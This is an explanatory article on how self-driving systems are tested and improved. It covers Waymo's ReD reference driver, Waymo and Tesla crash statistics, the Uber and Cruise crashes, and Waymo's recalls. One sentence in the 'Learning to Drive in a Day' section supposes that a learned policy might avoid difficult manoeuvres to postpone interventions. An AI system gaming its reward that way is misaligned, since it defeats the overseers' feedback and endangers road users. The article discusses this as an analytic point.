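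NIEON mainly describes when a person reacts. In June 2026 Waymo introduced a successor, ReD (for Reference Driver), which also chooses between braking and swerving and can revise that choice. Waymo (2026) says the model runs without hand-written rules or human labelling, so it could cover test sets with thousands of scenarios. ReD is based on *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Waymo and Delft University of Technology published in *Nature Communications*. Four of its seven authors work at Waymo.

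The model rests on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which people act so as to avoid being surprised. At each moment the simulated driver:

1. estimates where the other vehicle is from how large it looks and how fast it grows, and misses changes too small for a human eye;
2. imagines many paths the vehicle could take, favouring those that obey the rules of the road;
3. adds up how badly its own current plan fits those paths;
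4. makes a new plan once the total passes a threshold.

In one run, the simulated driver was following another car at 15 metres per second with a gap of 1.5 seconds when the car ahead braked hard. The driver took 0.6 seconds to perceive this, another 0.6 seconds to reach the threshold and 0.2 seconds to move its foot to the brake, a total of 1.4 seconds.

Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model by hand until it matched human behaviour in two situations, a braking car ahead and an oncoming car that crosses into the driver's lane. They then tested it, unchanged, on a third, in which a car turns right at a junction without giving way. The model's typical reaction times were mostly within 0.2 seconds of those measured for people in a driving simulator. This is good evidence that the model works beyond the situations it was adjusted for, although there were only 26 human responses for each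 version of the scene.

The model also crashes in situations where people do. When the oncoming car headed straight for the driver at a shallow angle, most human participants collided with it, and so did the model in 82 percent of runs. Having the model evaluate ten times as many plans cut this to 52 percent. A version that predicted the other car's path without uncertainty avoided all of these collisions by swerving earlier than people do, but this could be dangerous if the other car turned back.

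Reproducing these human failures is useful for a psychological model, but it makes a safety test easier to pass. If the reference driver crashes in most runs of a scene, an automated car can crash there too and still compare well. That standard is reasonable if the aim is to match a careful person, but less reasonable if the car's sensors and computer could have avoided the crash.

The published model is also not yet suitable for judging driving in general. The researchers tested it against one other vehicle at a time, which never reacted to the driver. They note that the model would need additional rules of perception to handle a pedestrian stepping into the road, and that it leaves out rain, darkness and glare. They also consider it impractical to adjust the model by hand on a large scale. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders can check these limits.

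### Waymo's record on the road

The reference drivers are meant to predict what happens after release, and Waymo's cars have now driven enough miles to check part of that prediction. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo publishes their crashes and compares the total, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same areas.

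| Crash outcome | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% | 85–97% |
| Cyclist injured | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |

The counts in the first three rows follow from Waymo's percentages and differences. The intervals come from the standard calculation for rare events, with the human benchmark taken as exact, so they account for chance variation but not for errors in the benchmark.

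The benchmark starts with police-reported crashes and total mileage in the counties where Waymo operates, limited to passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. Waymo then gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the injury-crash figure for human drivers, because NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the expected number of injury crashes would be about 696, and the reduction would still be 74 percent.

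The differences between cities are a reason for some caution. Waymo's injury rate per million miles is 0.67 in San Francisco and 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. San Francisco's streets may be that much more dangerous, or its people may report injuries more often. Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may vary by location. If the Los Angeles benchmark applied in San Francisco, the reduction there would be 73 percent instead of 90.

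The figure for serious crashes is also uncertain because Waymo counts a crash as serious only when a police report confirms the severity, and lists the severity as unknown if it cannot get the report in time. With only three confirmed cases, three more would lower the estimated reduction in serious crashes from 95 to 90 percent. The benchmark does not account for the time of day either, although crash rates are higher late at night.

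Waymo's lower injury rate could partly reflect that its cars sometimes drive empty, with fewer people inside to injure. Comparing airbag deployments largely avoids this problem, because a Waymo's airbags fire whether or not anyone is on board. The age of the cars also explains little of the difference, even though the average human drives an older car. In an insurance study of 25 million miles that Waymo describes, its cars had 90 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and 92 percent fewer than human-driven cars overall.

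Rear-end crashes have fallen least. Human drivers would have had 169 that caused injuries, and Waymo had 88, nearly half of all its injury crashes. Waymo does not separate the crashes in which its car was in front from those in which it was behind. The Chandler study suggests that its car was in front in many of them, since a stopped car can do little to avoid being hit from behind. Some may also have happened because the Waymo car braked when the driver behind did not expect it.

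Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an American campaign group, objects that Waymo's mileage is tiny compared with the 3.2 trillion miles Americans drive in a year. Waymo's cars have now driven 271 million miles, about 0.008 percent of that total. Waymo replies that the precision of the comparison depends on how many crashes its cars have had and how much their crash rate differs from that of human drivers, and hardly at all on the size of the human total. Waymo is right about injuries, but the critics have a point about deaths, and Waymo itself says it lacks the miles to compare those separately. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over 271 million miles, so a fleet no safer than they are would still have a 5 or 6 percent chance of causing none.

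When asked about deaths, Waymo still cites the Chandler simulations, which tested software from 2021. Its road record also covers older software because it combines every release since driverless service began. Waymo says the record shows how its cars have affected safety so far, and that it judges each new release separately before deploying it.

### Tesla and the other operators

For most of the miles that Tesla's driving software has covered, a customer has sat behind the wheel and been supposed to take over when it makes a mistake. If the software made one dangerous error every 10,000 miles and the driver caught 99 percent of them, the car would crash once every million miles. Without the driver, it would crash once every 10,000 miles. Crash rates from supervised driving measure the driver and software together, so they are almost no help in judging how safe the software is alone.

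Tesla publishes its results as miles driven per collision, which makes improvements hard to compare. If one system drives 1 million miles between crashes where people drive 750,000, and another drives 500,000 where people drive 250,000, both lead by 250,000 miles. But the first has 25 percent fewer crashes per mile than people, while the second has 50 percent fewer.

The choice of human crash rate matters just as much. In 2022 Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 vehicles were involved in crashes per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A company that counts its own cars in crashes should use the second figure, because with the first, a fleet as safe as the average driver would look 74 percent worse.

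Tesla began carrying robotaxi passengers in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the car. Companies that operate automated cars in the United States, including Tesla for its robotaxis, must report their crashes to NHTSA, even those that cause only minor damage. Calculating a crash rate also requires the miles driven, and comparing rates fairly requires knowing which streets the cars drove. Waymo releases both, along with the reference number of each crash. On Waymo's page, David Zuby of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, says he hopes other companies will do the same. Until they do, outsiders can't tell whether Waymo's results apply to automated driving in general.

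### What regulators ask for

American federal law does not require a regulator to approve a driving system before it goes on the road. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal standards, and NHTSA can intervene afterwards. California, though, requires a permit for driverless service. Waymo justifies its releases mainly through its own safety case, a structured argument from simulation, track tests and road data that the remaining risk is reasonable.

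Countries that approve vehicles in advance have had to decide how much to rely on simulation as evidence of safety. UN Regulation 157, which took effect in 2021 and covers automated lane keeping, lets manufacturers use simulation to support their safety argument, especially for situations that are hard to stage on a track. Manufacturers must show that the simulator is valid for the situation being tested and how its results correlate with physical tests.

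The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the aim that automated vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Waymo describes the ReD model in nearly the same words, and is working with regulators and standards bodies on how to apply such models. If one of these models becomes the official test, a regulator will have to decide how quickly a careful and competent driver reacts.

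## Learning on public roads

Tests before release can include only the dangers that somebody has recorded or thought of. Developers discover others on public roads, at first with a person in the car ready to take the wheel. After release, nobody in the car can correct a mistake, and the company may first learn of it from its own monitoring, a police citation or a video on social media.

### A real car that learned by trial and error

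Reinforcement learning can work in a real car if the task is simple enough. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) taught a small electric car to follow a lane on 250 metres of private road. They believed they were the first to do this with deep reinforcement learning.

The policy received the image from one camera, the car's speed and its steering angle, and output a new steering angle and a target speed. It started with random weights, and the software added noise to its outputs so that the car would try different actions. The reward at each moment was the car's forward speed. A run ended when the safety driver intervened or the car exceeded 10 km/h, so the total reward was highest when the car drove as far as it could without an intervention. The software then spent about 25 seconds adjusting the weights while the driver returned the car to the middle of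 the lane.

| Policy | Training runs | Distance driven in training | Training time | Interventions on the 250 m test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | – | – | – | 34 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | – | – | – | 11 |
| Learned from raw images | 35 | 299 m | 37 min | 1 |
| Learned from compressed images | 11 | 196 m | 15 min | 0 |

In the most successful version, a second network compressed each image into a short list of numbers. That version could drive the whole road after 11 runs averaging 18 metres.

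However, the car did not learn to avoid anyone. When other drivers wanted to use the road, the researchers could stop the run and remove it from the training. They had also worked out the training settings in a simulator beforehand.

The method did not become standard, partly because its reward gives less feedback as the car improves, a problem Kendall and colleagues point out. Their policy trained on raw images needed an intervention every 143 metres. A policy that needs one every 10,000 miles has to drive about 112,000 times as far to get the same feedback. It might also learn to avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as right turns in Britain, because that postpones the next intervention. Random steering that is only uncomfortable at 10 km/h on an empty road could kill someone in traffic. Alex Kendall went on to run Wayve, which has since built the GAIA world models. He co-founded the company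 in 2017, according to Claims Journal.

### What an intervention teaches

Developers still use interventions, but mostly as training data for other methods. Suppose a supervised car approaches the pedestrian beside the parked van at 30 mph without slowing. The safety driver brakes hard 0.8 seconds after the pedestrian appears and stops 1.5 metres short of her. The recording now contains a dangerous situation that the policy's own driving led to, and shows how a human got out of it. A developer can add the human's braking to the cloning data, much as DAgger adds an expert's labels.

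The safety driver's rescue is a poor example to copy by itself because it came late, after the driver had waited to see whether the car would brake. A policy that learned only from such rescues would also wait, so the developer has to mark the moments before the rescue as mistakes and find a better action for them, for instance by searching in a simulator.

Safety drivers often intervene for reasons unrelated to danger, such as feeling nervous or wanting a different route. To find out which interventions prevented a crash, a developer can simulate what would have happened if the driver had not intervened. Waymo did this in a 2020 report on 6.1 million miles in Arizona, nearly all with a safety driver. It counted 47 collisions and minor contacts, 29 of which happened only in simulation. The number of simulated collisions depends on how the simulated road users react.

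### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, a policy receives live sensor data and plans as if it were driving, while a person or an older version of the software controls the car. Tesla announced in 2016 that it would do this in its customers' cars.

The useful moments are when the policy and the driver disagree. If a million cars each drove 30 miles a day and one disagreement occurred every 100 miles, they would produce 300,000 a day, so software in the car has to select which to upload. It might upload a moment when the driver brakes hard while the policy plans to keep its speed. It might also upload the opposite case, when the policy plans to brake hard but the driver sees no reason to, which can reveal false alarms without causing a rear-end crash.

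Shadow mode adds no risk because the new policy doesn't control the car, but this also makes it an open-loop test, which cannot show how steering errors would build up. Agreement between the driver and the policy is also weak evidence that the policy is safe. If the driver passes the van at 30 mph and the policy would have done the same, the software records no problem unless somebody steps out, even if that speed is unsafe.

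### Safety drivers and customers

A company can select and train its safety drivers, limit their shifts, film them and put two in each car. Tesla relies mostly on customers to supervise Full Self-Driving (FSD), its driver-assistance software. Customers drive far more miles than safety drivers do, on a greater variety of roads, so they encounter rare situations more often. But they have no professional training and are occupied with their own trips, and the company cannot ask each of them why they intervened.

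Supervising becomes harder as the software improves. If a car needs an intervention every 10,000 miles, a safety driver who averages 30 mph for six hours a day will wait about eleven working weeks for one. A customer who drives 30 miles a day will wait eleven months.

Even paid supervisors can stop watching the road, as happened on 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates American transport accidents, reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded her earlier movements, so it could not predict her path. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a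 crosswalk.

The software detected the coming collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting to such an emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms, and relied on the safety driver to act. The car was then travelling at about 43 mph, and it hit her at 39 mph. Braking immediately at 7 metres per second squared would not have stopped it in time, but would have cut the impact speed to about 15 mph.

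The safety driver had been looking at her phone until about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and driver oversight among the contributing factors. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. Counting interventions would not have revealed a problem on that stretch of road, because the person who should have intervened was not watching.

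### What NHTSA is investigating at Tesla

Supervision is also weak when the same conditions affect both the cameras and the person. In October 2024, after four crash reports, NHTSA began to investigate how FSD performs in sun glare, fog and airborne dust. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that the agency has since upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. Infostart's *Bajban a Tesla önvezető álmai* (2026), a Hungarian report based on Reuters, says the case covers about 3.2 million vehicles and that this stage is usually the last before a recall.

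By March 2026, NHTSA had linked nine crashes, one of them fatal, to the trouble Tesla's FSD cameras have seeing in conditions such as low sun, and it was examining six more. In several, the car lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency is also looking at whether FSD warns the driver in time when its cameras can't see well enough. That warning matters most when the sun is also in the driver's eyes. Outsiders can't judge the evidence because nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's page are either fully redacted or Tesla's requests for redaction.

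NHTSA opened a separate investigation in October 2025 into FSD running red lights and entering opposing lanes. It is also weighing a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless Robotaxis speed in active school zones (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The petitioner supplied three links to videos, so the allegation is far from established.

Drivers can also override the software and still crash. Campbell (2026) reports such a case in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*. A developer who treated every override as a correction would sometimes train the policy on human driving that was worse than the software's.

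### People who did not agree to take part

Elaine Herzberg had not agreed to take any risk, unlike a safety driver who accepts the job or a Tesla customer who switches on FSD. Critics of road testing argue that a company should not improve its product by putting bystanders at risk, because they have had no say and can avoid the risk only by staying off the street.

Developers reply that nobody consents to human drivers either. They add that if automated cars injure fewer people than the drivers they replace, keeping them off the road to perfect them leaves more people injured in the meantime. This is a serious argument for a system with a good record, such as Waymo's. Uber could not make it in 2018, when it could at most hope that its test miles would prevent injuries later.

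After Waymo's cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, the school district asked the company to stop driving while children were getting on and off. The hours were 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and 3 to 7 p.m., according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). The district says Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Asked about the federal investigation, Waymo pointed to its overall record, including twelve times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers have.

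Waymo's overall safety record doesn't justify a particular hazard that the company knows about and could avoid. Suspending service during both rush hours would have been expensive and might have put some passengers back into more dangerous cars, but Waymo could have kept the benefit of its service for the rest of the day. It could also have tried to route its cars away from bus stops.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

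On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but ran over her before stopping. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and explained in its filing that the software had mistaken the crash for a side impact. Moving out of traffic is sensible after a minor side impact. Engineers hired by Cruise's lawyers later found that the woman's legs had stayed in view of a side camera, but the software had not kept track of her. Cruise changed the software so that the car would stay where it was after a crash like this.

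None of this establishes whether the fault lay in training data, hand-written logic or both. But the usual trial-and-error training would not have prevented it, because simulators often end a run at the first collision, and a policy trained that way does not learn what to do next. Cruise estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might have happened once in 10 million to 100 million miles. Test driving would be unlikely to reveal a crash that rare, and a simulator would reveal it only if somebody had thought to include a person trapped under the car.

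California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. The company eventually admitted giving NHTSA a false report that left out the dragging. Other developers can learn from a crash only if they know what happened, so the omission mattered to them too. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Waymo's recalls

Robotaxis rarely have to go to a garage for a recall. Waymo owns its cars and updates them remotely, so a recall is often the official record of a repair it has already made. For example, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, on collisions with gates and chains, dates from May 2025 but covers software from before a November 2024 release. The table lists five later recalls.

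| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | Immediate response | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on past stopped school buses | Software update in November 2025 | More violations |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for floodwater but did not stop | Limits by weather and location | Service paused in Georgia and Texas |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | Temporary freeway limits, better handling of closures | Seven more events in May |
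| November 2026 | 4,488 | Drove in closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving | Waymo still working on a remedy |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Moved off after losing sight of a traffic officer | Software update, finished in November | – |

Waymo left the cause field blank in its filings on school buses, floods and construction zones, but its descriptions of the faults give some idea of what went wrong.

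**School buses.** Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that release, cars that were stopped or stopping for a school bus sometimes began to drive on while its lights were still flashing, because the feature treated them as blocking the bus.

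A hypothetical example shows how an improvement could do this. Suppose the car moves out of the way when it estimates a more than 50 percent chance that a bus is about to move. For a stopped school bus, the old software estimated 20 percent and the new software estimates 60, so the same rule now makes the car drive past the children. The new predictions may still be more accurate on average, since most stopped city buses do pull out within seconds. Waymo does not say whether the change involved retraining, but it attributes the fault to how two parts worked together, which testing each part separately could miss.

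Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case of one of its cars driving around a stopped school bus on 22 September. Its engineers identified the behaviour in October while investigating a rise in such events. NHTSA opened its own investigation on 17 October because of media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and its safety chief told KSAT that the cars now did better than human drivers around school buses.

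The violations continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus, and it asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. An update to the prediction software could not have prevented the assistant's mistake. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so doing better than human drivers is not a demanding standard here.

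In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the remedy had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of came after the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

**Flooded roads.** On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio reached a flooded road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed and kept going, as Waymo reports in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood carried the car into a creek, and crews recovered it four days later. Another Waymo had to be rescued from high water in the city on 4 April, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026).

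The car had detected the water, so the error was at least partly in its decision. A reward that penalised stopping on a fast road too heavily could produce this behaviour, but so could a hand-written rule. Two months earlier, Waymo had given a flooded cul-de-sac as an example of a scene its world model could generate. Simulated floods help only if the developer trains and tests the car on the relevant ones, which in this case were floods on faster roads.

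Waymo's first remedy was to use weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that might flood. It was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the recall on 6 May.

In April 2026, six Waymos in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo explains that its cars gave too much priority to avoiding other dangers on the freeway, did not recognise the construction zone, or both.

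These faults require different fixes. A car that fails to recognise a closure needs better perception, perhaps from more examples of cones and signs. A car that recognises the closure but enters it to avoid something else needs to rank dangers differently. Waymo's update addressed both faults and made the cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

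On 5 November three Waymos entered an active construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco, and the next day another tried to get past police cars that were holding back traffic. California banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets.

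Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) reports that the recall for closed freeway lanes covers eleven incidents, none of which involved a collision.

The other recall follows a crash in May. A police officer directing traffic had signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. Passing cars then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the Waymo moved forward and collided with another vehicle. A policy that acts only on current sensor data would make this mistake, though Waymo has not published enough to show that this was the reason. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces a report on what is probably the same crash, which happened in Austin at 8 mph with no reported injuries.

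### Quick fixes

In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Phil Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that Waymo kept its cars running after quick fixes for all three problems, and that more incidents followed. He doubts that any company can track every flood and roadwork site well enough to steer its cars around them. He wrote this in June, before the new construction-zone software had been tested in months of driving. The incidents in November strengthen his case.

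He also asks whether Waymo's move towards end-to-end learning has made faults harder to fix. That is plausible, because retraining a network to remove one fault may change its behaviour elsewhere. The recall filings don't settle the question, because they don't identify which parts of the system were learned, and the school-bus fault may well have been in a hand-written rule.

In Waymo's favour, the company reported no collisions from the school-bus fault or in the closed freeway lanes. It can also restrict its whole fleet within a day, which nobody can do with human drivers who ignore school buses.

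### From a failure to a training scene

Developers have to notice a driving mistake before they can correct it. Waymo uses an AI critic to look for bad driving in the millions of miles its cars cover each week and in tens of billions of simulated miles. The critic checks for danger, broken traffic laws, rough braking and poor progress through turns. Engineers can then concentrate on the hardest cases.

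Such a critic must raise very few false alarms. Suppose the fleet drives 5 million miles a week and makes a serious mistake every 100,000 miles. A critic that catches 90 percent of these mistakes finds 45 a week. If it also raises a false alarm every 1,000 miles, engineers receive 5,000 false alarms, or about 111 for each real mistake it catches. The critic can also have the same flaws as the driving software. If both treat moving out of a bus's way as good driving, the critic may not flag a car that passes a school bus. Waymo says the critic keeps the driving software from "grading its own homework", but has not published how many failures the critic misses.

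Once engineers have found a failure, they can turn it into training and test scenes. For a car that entered a construction zone, the work might go like this:

1. They rebuild the event in a simulator and check that the old software makes the same mistake. If it doesn't, the simulator lacks something that mattered.
2. They vary the scene. DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), a Chinese column on the Waymo recall, suggests changing the car's speed, the position of the cones and the behaviour of nearby drivers.
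3. They retrain the policy, or change the reward or a rule, depending on what failed.
4. They test the result on variants they kept out of training, on similar roads with no closure, and on a large set of ordinary drives.
5. They release it to part of the fleet first and watch for new problems.

The column also describes World Engine, a research system from the University of Hong Kong, Huawei and Tsinghua University. The system finds dangerous moments in driving logs, rebuilds them as interactive scenes and generates variants for reinforcement learning.

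Engineers can learn by varying scenes such as a January 2026 crash in Santa Monica, California. A schoolgirl got out of a car in a queue and ran into the road between two vehicles, much like the pedestrian beside the parked van. A Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked but still hit her, and she reported minor injuries, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Waymo says the car had slowed to under 6 mph and that an attentive human would have hit her harder, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026).

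That may be true of a human who was also driving at 17 mph. But equally hard braking over the same distance reduces the square of a car's speed by the same amount, whatever its starting speed. Here that amount was 17² − 6², or 253, so a car approaching at about 16 mph (√253) would have stopped just before reaching her. The more useful lesson may therefore be to drive slightly more slowly past a queue of cars outside a school. A system trained only on the moment after she appeared would not learn this.

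### When a fix makes something else worse

Safety training can improve a policy in some scenes and make it worse in others. DoNews reports that Shuo Feng, who led the work on specially trained test traffic, and colleagues at the University of Michigan call this the seesaw effect. To counter it, they choose the most informative failures and have the model learn from them in stages, instead of adding every failure to the training data.

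An update might make cars stop more readily for cones but also add one needless stop every 10,000 miles. A fleet that drives 5 million miles a week would then make 500 more needless stops each week, some with another car close behind. Needless hard braking by Cruise cars led to collisions and injuries, and the company had to recall nearly 1,200 vehicles.

After a fix, a company needs about 3,000 encounters in a row without a violation to show with 95 percent confidence that its cars wrongly pass fewer than one in 1,000 stopped school buses. If a later release changes how the car predicts other road users, as a Waymo release did in August 2025, those encounters may no longer count as evidence that the fix works.
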